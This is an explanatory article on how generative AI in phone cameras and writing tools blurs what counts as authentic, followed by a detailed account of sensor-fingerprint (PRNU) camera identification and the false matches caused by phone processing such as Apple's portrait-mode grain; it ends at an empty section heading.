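# What counts as human-made when cameras and writing tools contain generative AI

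## What does a phone do to a photograph, and a writing tool to a text?

Generative AI is software that produces new pictures, sound or text using patterns extracted from a very large number of examples. At first, the public used it through separate products such as image generators and chatbots. Phone makers and software companies have since built it into cameras, photo editors, email programs and keyboards. A holiday photograph or an email to a landlord can now contain parts that AI generated, sometimes at the user's request and sometimes without the user noticing.

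Forensic examiners, courts, teachers and companies that sell AI detectors all have to decide whether items are genuine. They do this by comparing each item, explicitly or by habit, with a reference class, the set of items they already accept as authentic. An examiner who finds that a picture looks wrong for a phone photograph has some collection of phone photographs in mind, so the judgment depends on what phones ordinarily do to photographs.

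### From light to file

A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes that turn light into electrical charge. In *Mobile Computational Photography*, Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues (2021) put a phone's sensor at roughly 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 for many professional cameras, and estimate that the phone's small aperture gathers about a hundredth of the light. But the phone has about a hundred times more computing power than the camera, and most phone camera software is designed to compensate for the lack of light.

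A phone's camera sensor records one number per pixel, and each number measures only one colour because a red, green or blue filter covers each photodiode. A dedicated chip, the image signal processor, first cleans these raw readings. It subtracts the small positive value that the sensor reports even in darkness, replaces dead pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours, and brightens the edges of the frame, where the lens delivers less light. In the next step, demosaicing, the software estimates the two colours each pixel lacks from the surrounding pixels, giving more weight to similar neighbours so that colours do not smear across edges. Two of the three colour values at each pixel of nearly every digital photograph are therefore estimates, which Delbracio and colleagues jokingly call "made up" in a footnote.

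Phones also rarely use a single exposure. While the camera app is open, the phone keeps capturing frames and overwriting the oldest. When the user presses the shutter, Google's HDR+ software picks one frame close to that instant as the base, aligns between two and eight frames tile by tile, and merges them while they are still raw readings. If a tile differs from the base by more than noise would explain, for instance because a child moved or the alignment failed, the software uses the base frame there. In a still scene, averaging *N* frames cuts random noise by a factor of √*N*, so nine frames cut it to a third. Merging adds real measurements, but they no longer come from one instant.

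The remaining steps adjust appearance. White balance divides each colour channel by an estimate of the colour of the light falling on the scene, so that a white shirt comes out white under a yellow lamp. Tone mapping squeezes the sensor's 1,024 to 16,384 brightness levels into the 256 or 1,024 of the final file, usually with more contrast. Manufacturers tune colour to taste, and Delbracio and colleagues report that some sell the same camera with more vivid settings in Asia and South America than in Europe and North America. Noise reduction, in its classical form, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the noisy ones:

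ŷ_j = Σ_i w_ij · y_i

Here the weights *w* add up to one and are larger for pixels that are nearby or look similar. Sharpening subtracts a blurred copy *Gu* from the picture *u* to isolate the edges, then adds a fraction κ of them back, giving *u* + κ(*u* − *Gu*). This can exaggerate an edge but cannot create one where the input has none. Finally, the phone compresses the result, typically as a JPEG, and saves it with metadata such as the time, place and exposure.

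### Which steps can add something that was not there

Each of these steps can run on fixed arithmetic rules that engineers wrote and tuned by hand. In 2021 Delbracio and colleagues still considered neural networks impractical for noise reduction on phones, because they needed too much computation and sometimes produced unrealistic artifacts. But the Pixel 7, which Google released in 2022, uses a neural network to remove noise from night photographs (McHugh-Johnson, 2023). For the iPhone 17 Pro, Apple (2025) advertised a pipeline with "more machine learning" to preserve detail, reduce noise and improve colour. According to Lux's review of the phone's camera, Apple said in its keynote that it also used deep learning for demosaicing, which works on the raw readings at the start of the pipeline.

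A step that uses a trained model is generative only when the model supplies detail that was not in the input. Whether it does depends largely on what developers reward during training. A reconstruction objective penalises every pixel that differs from the true picture. If a blurred input fits two sharp originals equally well, the average of the two has the smallest expected squared error, so the network returns a soft image. Perceptual and generative objectives reward output that looks like a real photograph. A smear halfway between an "i" and an "l" does not look like real print, so a network trained this way tends to output one sharp letter, which may be the wrong one.

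*Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) includes a distant photograph of a printed line in which AI enhancement turned "mail" into "mall"; a closer shot confirms the true word. In other examples, a licence plate's R and M become A and N, and a QR code that scans in a dark photograph stops scanning after a low-light model brightens it. The researchers, from the University of Toronto and Samsung, place the risk mainly in the last stages of the camera's processing. Early stages aim to recover the signal accurately and rarely invent anything, whereas digital zoom and low-light enhancement are the most prone to it. Most inventions are harmless, such as a crisper edge or a more convincing texture. The researchers picked some of their examples by hand, and they used publicly available models because the intermediate images inside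 a commercial phone are hard to obtain, so the paper shows what kind of error can occur but not how often.

### Zoom, night mode and object removal

The long zoom on Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which went on sale in 2025, is the clearest example of generative AI in a phone camera. Up to 30x, the phone relies on a burst of frames. The photographer's hand shakes slightly, so the frames sample the scene at points a fraction of a pixel apart, and merging them onto a finer grid recovers detail that no single frame holds. The frames must be aligned to within half a pixel, which Delbracio and colleagues consider difficult, if not impossible, in darker scenes or beyond 2x magnification. Longer lenses and upscaling software provide the remaining magnification up to 30x.

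Past that point, little detail is left to recover. The telephoto camera has 48 megapixels at 5x, according to Google's *Get unbelievable photos from incredible distances with Pro Zoom*. At 100x, the phone uses a twentieth of the frame in each direction, or one four-hundredth of its area. That leaves about 120,000 pixels, each recording a single colour. A 12-megapixel photograph, a common size on phones, has a hundred times as many. Combining several frames helps somewhat but does not make up the difference.

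A diffusion model fills in the missing detail. Developers add noise to images in stages and train the model to reverse the process, so that it can generate a new picture from pure noise. Google instead starts from the enlarged crop and runs the model in a single step, which takes seconds on the phone. According to Google's *See Pixel 10 Pro's new zoom tech in action*, the model works from the few details present, such as shapes and colours, and "fills in the rest of the missing information". The Pixel 11 Pro extends the zoom range to 120x (Boone and Rathi, 2026, *The Pixel 11 series*).

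The less detail a crop contains, the more the model has to fill in. For Android Authority's *The Pixel 10 Pro's 100x zoom is Google's most controversial use* (2025), the reviewer ran a diffusion upscaler eight times on one low-resolution face, with identical settings, and got eight slightly different people. The test did not use Google's model, but it shows why Google turns its own model off when the subject is a person. PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro Review* (2026) found this exemption still in place a year later. Google does apply the model to machines and buildings. In another Android Authority test, a passenger jet at 100x came out with very thin wings and an engine that did not touch the wing. The phone keeps the unprocessed picture beside the enhanced one and records the AI processing in the file.

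A night-mode photograph is harder to classify. *Night Sight* (Levoy and Pritch, 2018) describes a Google camera mode that worked mostly by collecting more light. The phone captured up to 15 frames of up to a third of a second each, or six one-second frames on a tripod, then aligned and averaged them. A trained model corrected the colour balance, and a tone curve kept the shadows dark so that the scene still looked like night. None of these steps adds an object or a letter. But the picture shows colours that a person standing there could not have seen, because human colour vision fails in very dim light, and Levoy and Pritch say that Night Sight makes scenes "brighter than reality".

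The Pixel 7's neural network made night photos depend less on measured light and more on estimation. McHugh-Johnson explains that cleaner night pictures had previously required more frames or longer ones, and that the network let Google cut the exposure time in half. That roughly halves the measured light, and the network's estimate makes up the difference. On the Pixel 11 series, Night Sight captures up to four and a half times faster than on earlier models, which Boone and Rathi credit to the combination of better sensors, a new image processor and redesigned software. The basic Pixel 11's main sensor is only 56 percent more sensitive than its predecessor's, so software presumably accounts for much of the remaining speedup. Research systems already go further. *Learning to See in the Extremely Dark* (2025) describes a diffusion model that restores very dark raw images and uses its generative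 ability to reach a "visually satisfactory" result. Whether a given phone's night mode includes a generative step depends on the training objective of a network that the photographer never sees, and McHugh-Johnson does not describe the objective for Google's.

Object removal is a deliberate edit. In Apple's Clean Up tool, the user circles a stranger or an overhead wire and a model paints in a plausible background, as Engadget's *How to use the AI Clean Up tool in iOS 27* explains. Two newer tools in iOS 27, which Apple (2026) announced in June, also generate missing parts of a scene. Extend adds picture beyond the original border. Spatial Reframing shifts the apparent camera position and generates content only where the shift exposes something the camera did not record. Users of all three tools know that the picture has changed.

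A phone can also invent a scene without the photographer intending it, though. According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, the phone's Auto Best Take examines up to 150 frames of a group photograph and automatically blends frames when no single one has everybody looking right. Even if every face comes from a real frame, the blended photograph shows a moment that never took place.

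### The same scale in writing

Writing tools form a comparable scale, running from repairs to wholesale composition.

| Kind of help | What the writer supplies | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling correction | Every word | The standard spelling of a word already there |
| Grammar correction | Every sentence | An ending, an article or a change of word order |
| Suggested phrases | The start of a sentence, or a message that needs an answer | The next few words, or a short reply |
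| Paragraph rewriting | The content and a first version | New wording, often in a new order |
| Drafting from notes | A few points or an instruction | Nearly all the wording and some of the content |

Phones now come with tools from much of this scale. In the June announcement, Apple listed spelling and grammar suggestions as the user types anywhere in the system, and suggested replies in Mail and Messages that draw on the user's writing style. By September, Apple (2026) was also promoting a way for users to write with Siri "by simply describing what they need". This feature belongs in the last row of the table.

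Correcting a misspelt word resembles repairing a dead pixel, because the surrounding text or pixels nearly determine the correction. Drafting an email from three notes resembles the 100x zoom, because the model has to produce a large output from a little input. Suggested phrases fall in between, like night mode. A single accepted suggestion is trivial, but a message made up of forty is mostly the software's wording, even though the writer approved each one.

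Writing tools differ from phone cameras in two ways. A writer usually sees a suggestion and accepts or rejects it, whereas a photographer has no say over demosaicing. Text also has no equivalent of a camera's raw readings. A word corrected by software is identical to the same word typed correctly the first time, so the finished text doesn't show which words were corrected. Even when software rewrites a whole paragraph, the only evidence in the text is the choice of words. Software that generates replies in the user's own style weakens that evidence further, since a natural way to test a doubtful message is to compare it with others by the same person.

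### Judging by content, by record or by planted signal

A detector is a program that estimates from an item's content alone whether AI made it. It may look for odd statistics in an image's noise or unusually predictable wording in an essay. Its developers build and test it on examples they have sorted into real and AI-made. If they count aircraft photos zoomed with a diffusion model or machine-polished essays as real, the detector's results will reflect that decision.

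A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that describes how the file was made and what happened to it afterwards. The main industry standard is C2PA, known publicly as Content Credentials. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, compare its signatures to those that secure online transactions. A record gives a file's history, such as capture by a camera followed by an edit with an AI tool, rather than relying on resemblance to other photographs. A person or a policy must then decide whether an item with that history counts as authentic. However, a screenshot does not carry the original file's record, and a signature guarantees only what the signing software received. Apple (2026), in a post launching its own system, which signs readings on the sensor, objects that C2PA records begin only after capture and that a compromise anywhere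 in the editing chain can go unnoticed. Apple is promoting a product, but the difficulty is real because software must process raw readings into a viewable picture, so someone has to vouch for that software as well.

A watermark is a signal that the generating or editing tool hides in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words. Google's SynthID is a widely used example, and Apple has announced that an update due before the end of 2026 will add SynthID to most photographs edited with Apple's AI tools. A watermark can survive a screenshot that would discard a provenance record. It is informative only when present, since a missing watermark may mean that no AI was involved, that the tool never added one, or that someone removed it.

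Masud and colleagues note that methods that rely on a signature or watermark are typically more accurate than methods that search the image for anomalies. But signatures and watermarks help only when an item carries one. Most photographs and nearly all prose in circulation carry neither, so often they can only be judged by their content.

For a long time "authentic" needed no definition of its own, because people applied it to whatever was not fake. Labelling schemes that mark only AI-made content still work this way, and Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that viewers then assume everything without a label is free of AI. But what remains after the fakes are removed now includes photographs of distant aircraft with details a model supplied, night scenes that a network partly estimated, group portraits of moments that never occurred, and emails that their senders approved but did not write.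 Stricter screening for fakes will not remove the machine-made parts, because they are in photographs of real events and messages from real people, which most of the people who made them would call genuine.

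## How does a sensor fingerprint link a photograph to a camera?

Small manufacturing flaws in a camera's image sensor leave the same faint pattern in every picture it takes. Forensic examiners call this pattern a sensor fingerprint, or PRNU (photo response non-uniformity), and use it to test whether a particular camera took a particular photograph. The pattern is usually present even in photographs that have no provenance record or watermark.

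Jan Lukas, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan of Binghamton University in New York State developed the method in 2005 and 2006. The university's announcement, *Research links digital images, cameras* (Barker, 2006), compared it to matching a bullet to a gun by the scratches on the bullet. Fridrich told Barker that defendants in child pornography cases often claimed that the images came from someone else's camera or did not show real children. Linking a picture to a device would answer both claims.

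### Why pixels differ

How many electrons a pixel produces from a given amount of light depends on the size of its light-sensitive area and on the silicon underneath. Neither is perfectly uniform across a sensor. Fridrich (2009), in *Advanced Steganographic and Digital Forensic Methods*, a report to the US Air Force, writes *Y* for the light that falls on a pixel and *K* for the pixel's deviation from the average. Leaving other noise aside, the pixel records

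Y + Y·K = Y(1 + K)

A pixel that is 1 percent too sensitive has *K* = 0.01. It reads 101 where its neighbours read 100, and 202 where they read 200. The error is multiplicative, meaning that it grows in proportion to the light. A flaw that added a fixed amount would give 101 and 201 instead. Sensors also have flaws of this type, such as dark current, a weak signal that appears even with the lens covered.

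The fingerprint almost vanishes in deep shadow because *K* multiplies the light. It also disappears from blown-out highlights, where every pixel is at its maximum value. It shows best in bright, smooth areas such as a pale sky, though even there it is invisible to the eye. Fridrich averaged 120 evenly lit images from a four-megapixel Canon G2 and found that pixel values varied by about 0.7 grey levels around a mean of 128, or roughly half a percent.

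The pattern has one value for each pixel on the sensor, so two sensors are extremely unlikely to share one, even if they came from the same production line. It remains stable for years and survives ordinary JPEG compression. Fridrich's tutorial *Digital image forensics* describes it as, in effect, an unintentional watermark.

### Building the fingerprint

The examiner first estimates the camera's fingerprint from reference images, which are photographs known to have come from that camera. The best reference images show almost nothing, because scene detail interferes with the estimate. Fridrich recommends out-of-focus pictures of a bright cloudy sky. Between 20 and 50 ordinary photographs also give a good estimate, and about half as many are enough if they show only sky. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, says 10 to 20 images are needed and describes estimating an iPhone's fingerprint from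 20 pictures of scenes such as sky or a blank wall.

A denoising filter *F* produces a smoothed copy of each reference image *I*. The examiner subtracts this copy and keeps the remainder, the noise residual:

W = I − F(I)

The usual filter separates a picture into finer and coarser detail and estimates how strongly the detail varies around each point (σ²). It then multiplies each detail value by σ² / (σ² + σ₀²), where σ₀² is the variance expected from noise alone. In a clear sky σ² is near zero, so the filter removes almost all the fine detail, and the fingerprint ends up in the residual. In foliage σ² is large, so the filter keeps most of the detail in the smoothed copy, including much of the fingerprint, and the residual contains traces of leaves. This makes heavily textured photographs hard to match.

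A single residual is mostly random noise, so the examiner combines many. Kirchner (2022), in *Sensor Fingerprints*, a review of the field, gives the standard model, in which the residual of the *l*-th image is the fingerprint scaled by brightness plus random noise η:

W_l = K·I_l + η_l

If the noise follows a bell curve of constant width, the most probable value of *K* is the one that minimises the sum of (W_l − K·I_l)² over all reference images. Setting the derivative to zero gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, which the software computes separately for each pixel:

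K̂ = Σ_l W_l·I_l / Σ_l I_l²

Suppose a pixel is 1 percent too sensitive and has brightness 50, 100 and 200 in three reference images. Its residuals would be 0.5, 1 and 2 without noise, but with noise they might be 0, 1.5 and 1.8. The formula then gives (0 + 150 + 360) / (2,500 + 10,000 + 40,000) = 0.0097, close to the true 0.01. An unweighted average of the three ratios would give 0.008. The formula does better here because it gives more weight to bright images, where the fingerprint is stronger relative to the noise. The variance of the estimate is the noise variance divided by Σ I_l², so doubling the number of equally bright images halves the variance.

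The estimate also picks up patterns that aren't specific to the individual sensor. Demosaicing, JPEG compression and the circuits that read out the sensor's rows and columns all leave regular traces, and cameras of the same model leave similar ones. These shared artifacts can make two different cameras look like the same camera. Most of them show up as a repeating signal in the row and column averages of the fingerprint, so the standard remedy is to subtract each row's mean from that row, and then each column's mean from that column. Kirchner also recommends a filter that suppresses repeating patterns elsewhere in the fingerprint. The subtracted row and column means help examiners recognise the camera's model.

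### Scoring a doubtful photograph

The examiner runs the doubtful photograph through the same filter and compares its residual *W* with *Z* = *I*·K̂, the fingerprint scaled to the photograph's own brightness. The comparison is a normalised correlation, which the software calculates for many relative positions, or shifts, *s* of the two patterns:

ρ(s) = Σ (W − W̄)(Z_s − Z̄) / (‖W − W̄‖ · ‖Z − Z̄‖)

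The sum runs over all pixels, a bar marks a mean, and Z_s is *Z* shifted by *s*. A perfect match would score 1, but real matches score far lower because random noise and leftover scene detail make up most of the residual.

The other shifts show whether a small correlation means anything. At a wrong shift, each pixel's residual meets some other pixel's flaw, so whatever correlation remains is due to chance. The peak-to-correlation energy, or PCE, divides the squared peak by the average squared correlation away from it:

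PCE = ρ(s_peak)² / [ (1 / (MN − |𝒩|)) · Σ_{s ∉ 𝒩} ρ(s)² ]

*M* and *N* are the image's dimensions, and 𝒩 is a small neighbourhood around the peak, usually 11 by 11 shifts, which the average leaves out. If the peak correlation is 0.012 and the mean squared correlation elsewhere is 0.000001, the PCE is 0.012² / 0.000001 = 144. Researchers have traditionally counted a PCE above 60 as a match, so this photograph matches the camera. A peak of 0.004 against the same background would give a PCE of 16, which is too low to count as a match.

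The square root of the PCE is the ratio of the peak to the typical chance correlation. A score of 144 means the peak is 12 times that correlation, and the threshold of 60 corresponds to 7.7 times. The test is more sensitive for larger images because chance correlations between unrelated patterns have a mean square of about one divided by the number of pixels. The background of 0.000001 corresponds to a one-megapixel image, and the same peak of 0.012 in a 12-megapixel image would score about 1,700.

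The calculation works only if each pixel of the photograph lines up with the sensor pixel that recorded it. If the photograph has been cropped, the software tries different shifts to find the alignment. If it has also been resized, the software enlarges it step by step and repeats the comparison at each size. Each extra position or size makes a high peak more likely to occur by chance, so a wider search needs a higher threshold. If the noise follows a bell curve, a threshold of about 18 limits false matches to one in 100,000 when the alignment is known. Fridrich calculated a threshold of 56.3 for a search over crops and sizes down to half scale.

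The search can also reveal what the camera did to the picture. After digital zoom, for example, the fingerprint shows exactly which part of the frame the camera enlarged. Fridrich found that the "24x" setting on a Canon S2 used the middle 1,280 by 960 pixels, which the manual did not mention.

Later versions change the method only slightly. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) uses only the green channel, which has the most sensor pixels and so needs the least interpolation. It also uses a signed PCE, which checks only the unshifted position and is negative when the correlation is negative. Binghamton University's *Camera Fingerprint* provides the original method as Matlab and Python code, and police forces use commercial programs built on the same principle.

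### The tests behind the threshold

The 2006 version used plain correlation and needed a separate threshold for each sensor. The maximum-likelihood formula and the row and column correction followed in 2008, and the PCE allowed one threshold to work for many cameras.

Fridrich's report describes a test of the improved method on 720 ordinary photographs taken with one Canon G2 over four years. Software cropped each one at random by up to half in each dimension, shrank it to as little as half size and compressed it as a JPEG. The method still identified the camera in all but two photographs, both heavily textured. Fridrich put 915 images from more than 100 other cameras through the same treatment, and none scored above 42.5.

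Scene content greatly affected the scores. In a separate test, Fridrich reduced five Canon G2 photographs to half size without compressing them. The one with large, bright, flat areas scored 24,767, and the most textured one scored 487. After strong JPEG compression, the first scored 144 and the second scored 58, barely above that test's threshold of 53.5.

Such trials are too small to measure a very low rate of false matches, and Fridrich considered it infeasible to take the millions of photographs needed. For *Large scale test of sensor fingerprint camera identification*, Goljan, Fridrich and Filler (2009) therefore tested over a million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, taken with 6,896 cameras of 150 models. According to Kirchner, at a PCE threshold of 60 the method linked 97.62 percent of images to the right camera and matched an image to a wrong camera about once in 42,000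 comparisons. Researchers widely adopted this threshold because of the result.

That error rate is low, but far higher than the theory predicts. If chance correlations followed a bell curve exactly, a wrong camera would score above 60 at a known alignment about five times in a thousand trillion comparisons. The observed rate was billions of times higher. Some of the excess may come from cameras that appear under two Flickr accounts, and Goljan and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on performance. Shared artifacts that survive the clean-up would also produce high scores between different cameras. Whatever the cause, an examiner who reports the theoretical probability greatly overstates the evidence.

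The rate also applies to a single comparison, but an investigator may search a whole database. If errors were independent, checking one photograph against 7,000 wrong cameras would produce at least one false match about 15 percent of the time. Geradts and Van Houten studied validation at that scale in *Identification of Cameras With Photo Response Non-Uniformity (PRNU) in Large Databases* (2010). They worked at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which supplies such software to police.

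A threshold of 60 also does not automatically work for other material. Fridrich tested a fingerprint from a heavily compressed Sony video clip against 22 unrelated camcorders, and one scored 157. The right camcorder scored about 1,200, so the match was still clear, but a threshold of 60 would have wrongly matched an unrelated camcorder. Video compression works in blocks, and the block edges leave an artifact that different camcorders share. The problem now also affects still photographs from recent phones. Loison and colleagues found that scores for the right and wrong phones overlap.

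### What a match shows

A valid match shows that the photograph's pixels came from a particular sensor. An investigator still needs other evidence of who was holding the camera. A match does not show that the scene was genuine, because the sensor leaves the same flaws in a picture of a staged event or a computer screen as in any other. The picture as a whole can also match after it has been edited. If someone replaces a tenth of the frame, the rest may still score in the thousands.

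Fridrich adds that a fingerprint indicates a natural image as opposed to a computer rendering. That holds only if nobody planted it. Kirchner describes how a forger can estimate an innocent person's fingerprint from photographs they have posted online and multiply it into any image *J*:

J′ = J(1 + α·K̂)

The factor α sets the strength of the copied fingerprint. If α is too low, the image does not match the victim's camera, and if it is too high, the image looks suspicious. The victim can sometimes expose the forgery, because a fingerprint estimated from public photographs retains faint traces of the scenes in them. Checking for these traces may mean examining every picture the victim has ever published.

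A failed match is even weaker evidence, because the photograph may be too dark or too textured, or someone may have erased the fingerprint. One way to erase it is to replace small patches with similar-looking patches from elsewhere in the same picture. In an example Kirchner gives, this cut the PCE from 5,617 to 32 with little visible damage. Journalists' sources and whistleblowers have legitimate reasons to use such tools.

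The lens also contributes to the signal. *An Analysis of Optical Contributions to a Photo-Sensor's Ballistic Fingerprints* (2018) tested three small sensors by photographing an evenly lit white panel through each of six lenses and then through a pinhole. PRNU accounted for nearly 75 percent of the matching signal's power, lens effects for 23 percent and dark current for 2.5 percent. With the pinhole, the average correlation was 0.062 instead of about 0.085, but the sensors still matched, so the sensor alone was enough to identify the camera. The six lenses, all of one type, gave very similar results, so lens effects common to a type could raise the match scores between different cameras of the same model.

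### Finding altered regions

An examiner who has a camera's fingerprint can also test a photograph piece by piece. Lukas, Fridrich and Goljan (2006) proposed this for cases where the examiner has the camera or other pictures taken with it. An area pasted in from another photograph lacks the fingerprint that belongs there. Material copied from elsewhere in the same photograph also stands out, because it carries the flaws of the pixels that originally recorded it.

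The software slides a window across the image, typically 64 by 64 or 128 by 128 pixels, and correlates the residual with the fingerprint at each position. A low correlation alone is weak evidence of editing, since an untouched shadow or hedge also scores low. The software uses about ten of the camera's photographs to model how the correlation depends on brightness, saturation and texture, then predicts a value for each window. It flags a window only if the measured correlation is low and the predicted one is high enough that the fingerprint should have been detectable. It then discards flagged areas smaller than 64 by 64 pixels as unreliable.

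In one of Fridrich's demonstrations, an editor used Photoshop to cover a girl with pieces of house siding from the same picture. The software located the altered region, and did so again after JPEG compression, light denoising and a change of brightness curve. The method can miss edits smaller than the window it analyses. It would also miss someone recolouring an ordinary stain to look like blood, because an edit that changes colours but leaves the underlying pixels in place keeps the fingerprint.

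A patch painted in by a generative tool such as Apple's Clean Up did not come from a sensor, so in principle it lacks the camera's fingerprint, just as a pasted patch does. But the window test assumes that the camera's own processing leaves the fingerprint in place and aligned everywhere else. Kirchner knew of no systematic study of how well the test works when that assumption fails.

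## What has phone software done to the sensor fingerprint?

For about fifteen years, researchers working on sensor fingerprints worried mainly about missed matches. Electronic image stabilisation, for example, shifts the picture relative to the sensor, so a photograph can fail to match the camera that took it. False matches seemed so rare that examiners treated a PCE above 60 as solid evidence. Amped Software, which sells matching software, gave an early public warning in *Is PRNU camera identification still reliable* (2020). It reported many false matches between different Samsung phones and fewer between Huawei phones. It also had similar concerns about Xiaomi phones and found less trouble with Apple's. The company still considered the foundations of the method valid.

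### False matches between phones of the same model

In *A leak in PRNU based source identification. Questioning fingerprint uniqueness* (2020), Iuliani, Fontani and Piva measured the problem on 33,255 Flickr photographs from 372 phones of 45 models and 114 standalone cameras of 25 models. To keep out edited pictures, they rejected files whose metadata named any of more than 90 editing programs. They also kept only one focal length per user, because many phones have several cameras, each with its own sensor. For each user, they built a fingerprint from 20 to 35 photographs, then compared it with the user's remaining pictures and with up to 200 taken by other people with the same model.

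At the usual threshold of 60, many older phones did well. The iPhone 6 Plus and the Galaxy S7 produced no false matches. But when the researchers compared a Galaxy S10 fingerprint with 12-megapixel photographs from other Galaxy S10s, 18.1 percent matched. The false match rate was 10.8 percent for the Galaxy A50 and 28.6 percent for Huawei's P20 Pro, although the test included only two P20 Pros. Of 13 iPhone models, the iPhone 11 Pro had a rate of 8.5 percent and the rest stayed below 1 percent. In the large Flickr test of 2009, the rate was about one in 42,000. If errors were independent, an examiner who checked a photograph against five unrelated Galaxy S10s would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one false match.

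Some of these apparent errors could be correct matches if one person had two Flickr accounts. Location tags made that unlikely for the iPhone 11 Pro and the Galaxy S10e, because they placed the matching phones far apart. Fujifilm's X-T30, a standalone camera, writes its serial number into every file, so the researchers could confirm that they were comparing different cameras. More than 60 percent of the pairings of different X-T30s still matched.

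Raising the threshold would not have solved the problem, because photographs from the wrong phone often scored well above the median for the right one. Portrait mode, which blurs the background, probably caused the iPhone errors, since most of the falsely matching pictures carried its metadata tag. The Samsung pictures had nothing unusual in their content or metadata. Huawei's Mate 20 Pro produced false matches at 10 and 20 megapixels but none at its full 40. This suggested pixel binning, in which the phone combines neighbouring sensor pixels to make a smaller picture, as the cause. But the Huawei P30 Lite also uses binning, and its false-match rate was negligible. Iuliani and colleagues left the cause open and asked other researchers to check their results.

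One possible explanation for the false matches was poor reference material, since Flickr users photograph whatever they like and scene detail leaks into the fingerprint. Albisani, Iuliani and Piva (2021) tested this in *Checking Prnu usability on modern devices*, using 550 photographs from 22 phones of five brands, a dataset described in CSP Lab's *PrnuModernDevices* (2022). Each phone took five flat pictures for its fingerprint, ten ordinary scenes and ten portraits with a blurred background. False matches still appeared in both the ordinary and the blurred pictures, so better reference images were not enough. On Samsung's S9 and S9+, every block the team analysed in the flat images correlated between the two phones, which left no usable fingerprint. Yet Iuliani and colleagues had found no false matches for the S9 and only 0.6 percent for the S9+. No explanation of this contradiction emerged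 until 2025.

### How a shared pattern produces a match

Nisar Bhat and Bianchi (2022), in *Investigating Inconsistencies in PRNU-Based Camera Identification*, proposed a simple model of the false matches. Phones of one model run the same software, which may leave the same shared artifact, ε, in their pictures. The artifact adds a third term to the usual model of a photograph's noise residual, written here for phone A:

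W = I·K_A + ε + η

Suppose the reference photographs from phone B contain the same artifact and have the same even brightness. The standard formula cannot tell the artifact from the sensor's flaws, so it returns roughly K_B + ε/I. Scaled to the brightness of the doubtful photograph, the fingerprint becomes

Z = I·K_B + ε

The score depends on the sum of W·Z over all pixels. The flaws of two different sensors are unrelated, so the products of K_A and K_B are positive about as often as negative and nearly cancel. The products of ε with itself are never negative, so they add up across the pixels. When the two pictures line up, this produces a sharp peak that looks just like a true match.

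Even a faint artifact can produce a high PCE. Suppose ε has a tenth of the strength of the residual W and half the strength of the scaled fingerprint Z. The correlation it causes is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. In a 12-megapixel image, chance correlations have a mean square of about one in 12 million, so the PCE is about 0.05² × 12,000,000 = 30,000. A correlation of about 0.0022 would be enough to pass 60. Adding reference photographs makes the problem worse, because averaging reduces the random noise but not the artifact.

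The model also predicts that a false match occurs only when both sides contain the artifact. Nisar Bhat and Bianchi tested this on 4,643 of the Flickr photographs, from 67 phones. They marked every picture that had taken part in a false match, then counted how often marked pictures from different phones of the same phone model matched each other. They matched 99.8 percent of the time for the Galaxy S10e and more than 70 percent for all but one of the Samsung groups, but only 10 to 30 percent for three Huawei groups. A single artifact per phone model thus fits the Samsung results well, whereas Huawei phones may leave several, depending on the shooting mode.

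They also trained a classifier on statistical relationships between neighbouring pixels. In a test of 1,392 photographs, it detected 98.8 percent of the affected ones and wrongly flagged none of the others. An examiner could use such a classifier to keep affected pictures out of a reference set, but it needs training examples from the exact phone model.

### The noise Apple adds to portraits

The iPhone artifact turned out to be deliberate. A large camera lens can keep a face sharp while the background goes soft, but a phone's small lens keeps nearly everything in focus. Portrait mode imitates the soft background with software. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025), in *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, worked out the steps. The phone takes an ordinary picture and estimates how far away each part of the scene is, then blurs the parts that should be out of focus.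 Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which removes most of the grain, including most of the sensor fingerprint. A perfectly smooth background next to a slightly grainy face looks artificial, so the phone adds grain back. In the blurred areas, the final picture is

Z = Y′ + γ·g(Y′)·P + Φ

Here Y′ is the blurred picture, γ grows with the camera's ISO (light sensitivity) setting, g adjusts the grain to the local brightness and Φ is leftover noise. The grain, P, is a fixed pattern that the phone reuses and that other iPhones also use. Portrait mode therefore replaces most of the real fingerprint in the background with a shared one.

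The researchers recovered P by photographing subjects against plain backgrounds and averaging the residuals. They compared the patterns from 20 combinations of iPhone model and iOS version. From the iPhone XR of 2018 onward, all the patterns matched at least in part, though some pairs matched only after the researchers flipped one pattern left to right. The pattern depends on software as well as hardware. An iPhone X with early software shared its pattern with the iPhone 8 Plus, but one running iOS 16.6 matched the newer models.

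This explains the errors that Iuliani and colleagues found on the iPhone 11 Pro. The three users whose fingerprints collided all had portraits among their reference photographs, so Apple's pattern had become part of their fingerprints. Every portrait scored far above the threshold against those fingerprints, whoever had taken it, while ordinary photographs from the wrong phone did not match.

Since P is known, software can find and exclude the affected areas. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues compare each block of 16 by 16 pixels with P and drop the blocks that correlate too strongly, both when they build the fingerprint and when they test a photograph. In one case, this lowered the score of a false match from 1.71 million to 4.62. On the iPhone 11 Pro pictures, the method completely separated the 27 from the right phone from the 86 from the wrong ones. An earlier remedy used the depth map that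 the phone saves with each portrait, but Apple's software does not follow that map exactly. In one portrait, the software kept only a girl's eyes sharp, but the depth map did not show them at all.

The separation was not perfect for the iPhone 12 mini and iPhone 15 running newer software. Apple now seems to leave the grain out of some places, such as edges. Those places are still blurred, so they contain little of the sensor's fingerprint, but the detection software does not recognise them as affected because they lack the grain.

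The pattern can also be useful evidence. A detector based on it recognised 401 of 402 iPhone portraits and raised no false alarms on 9,677 other photographs. It also recognised all 48 portraits sent through WhatsApp, which by default shrinks pictures from 12 megapixels to 2. A match indicates an iPhone portrait and narrows down the model and software version, but cannot identify an individual phone.

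### Samsung's diagonal patterns

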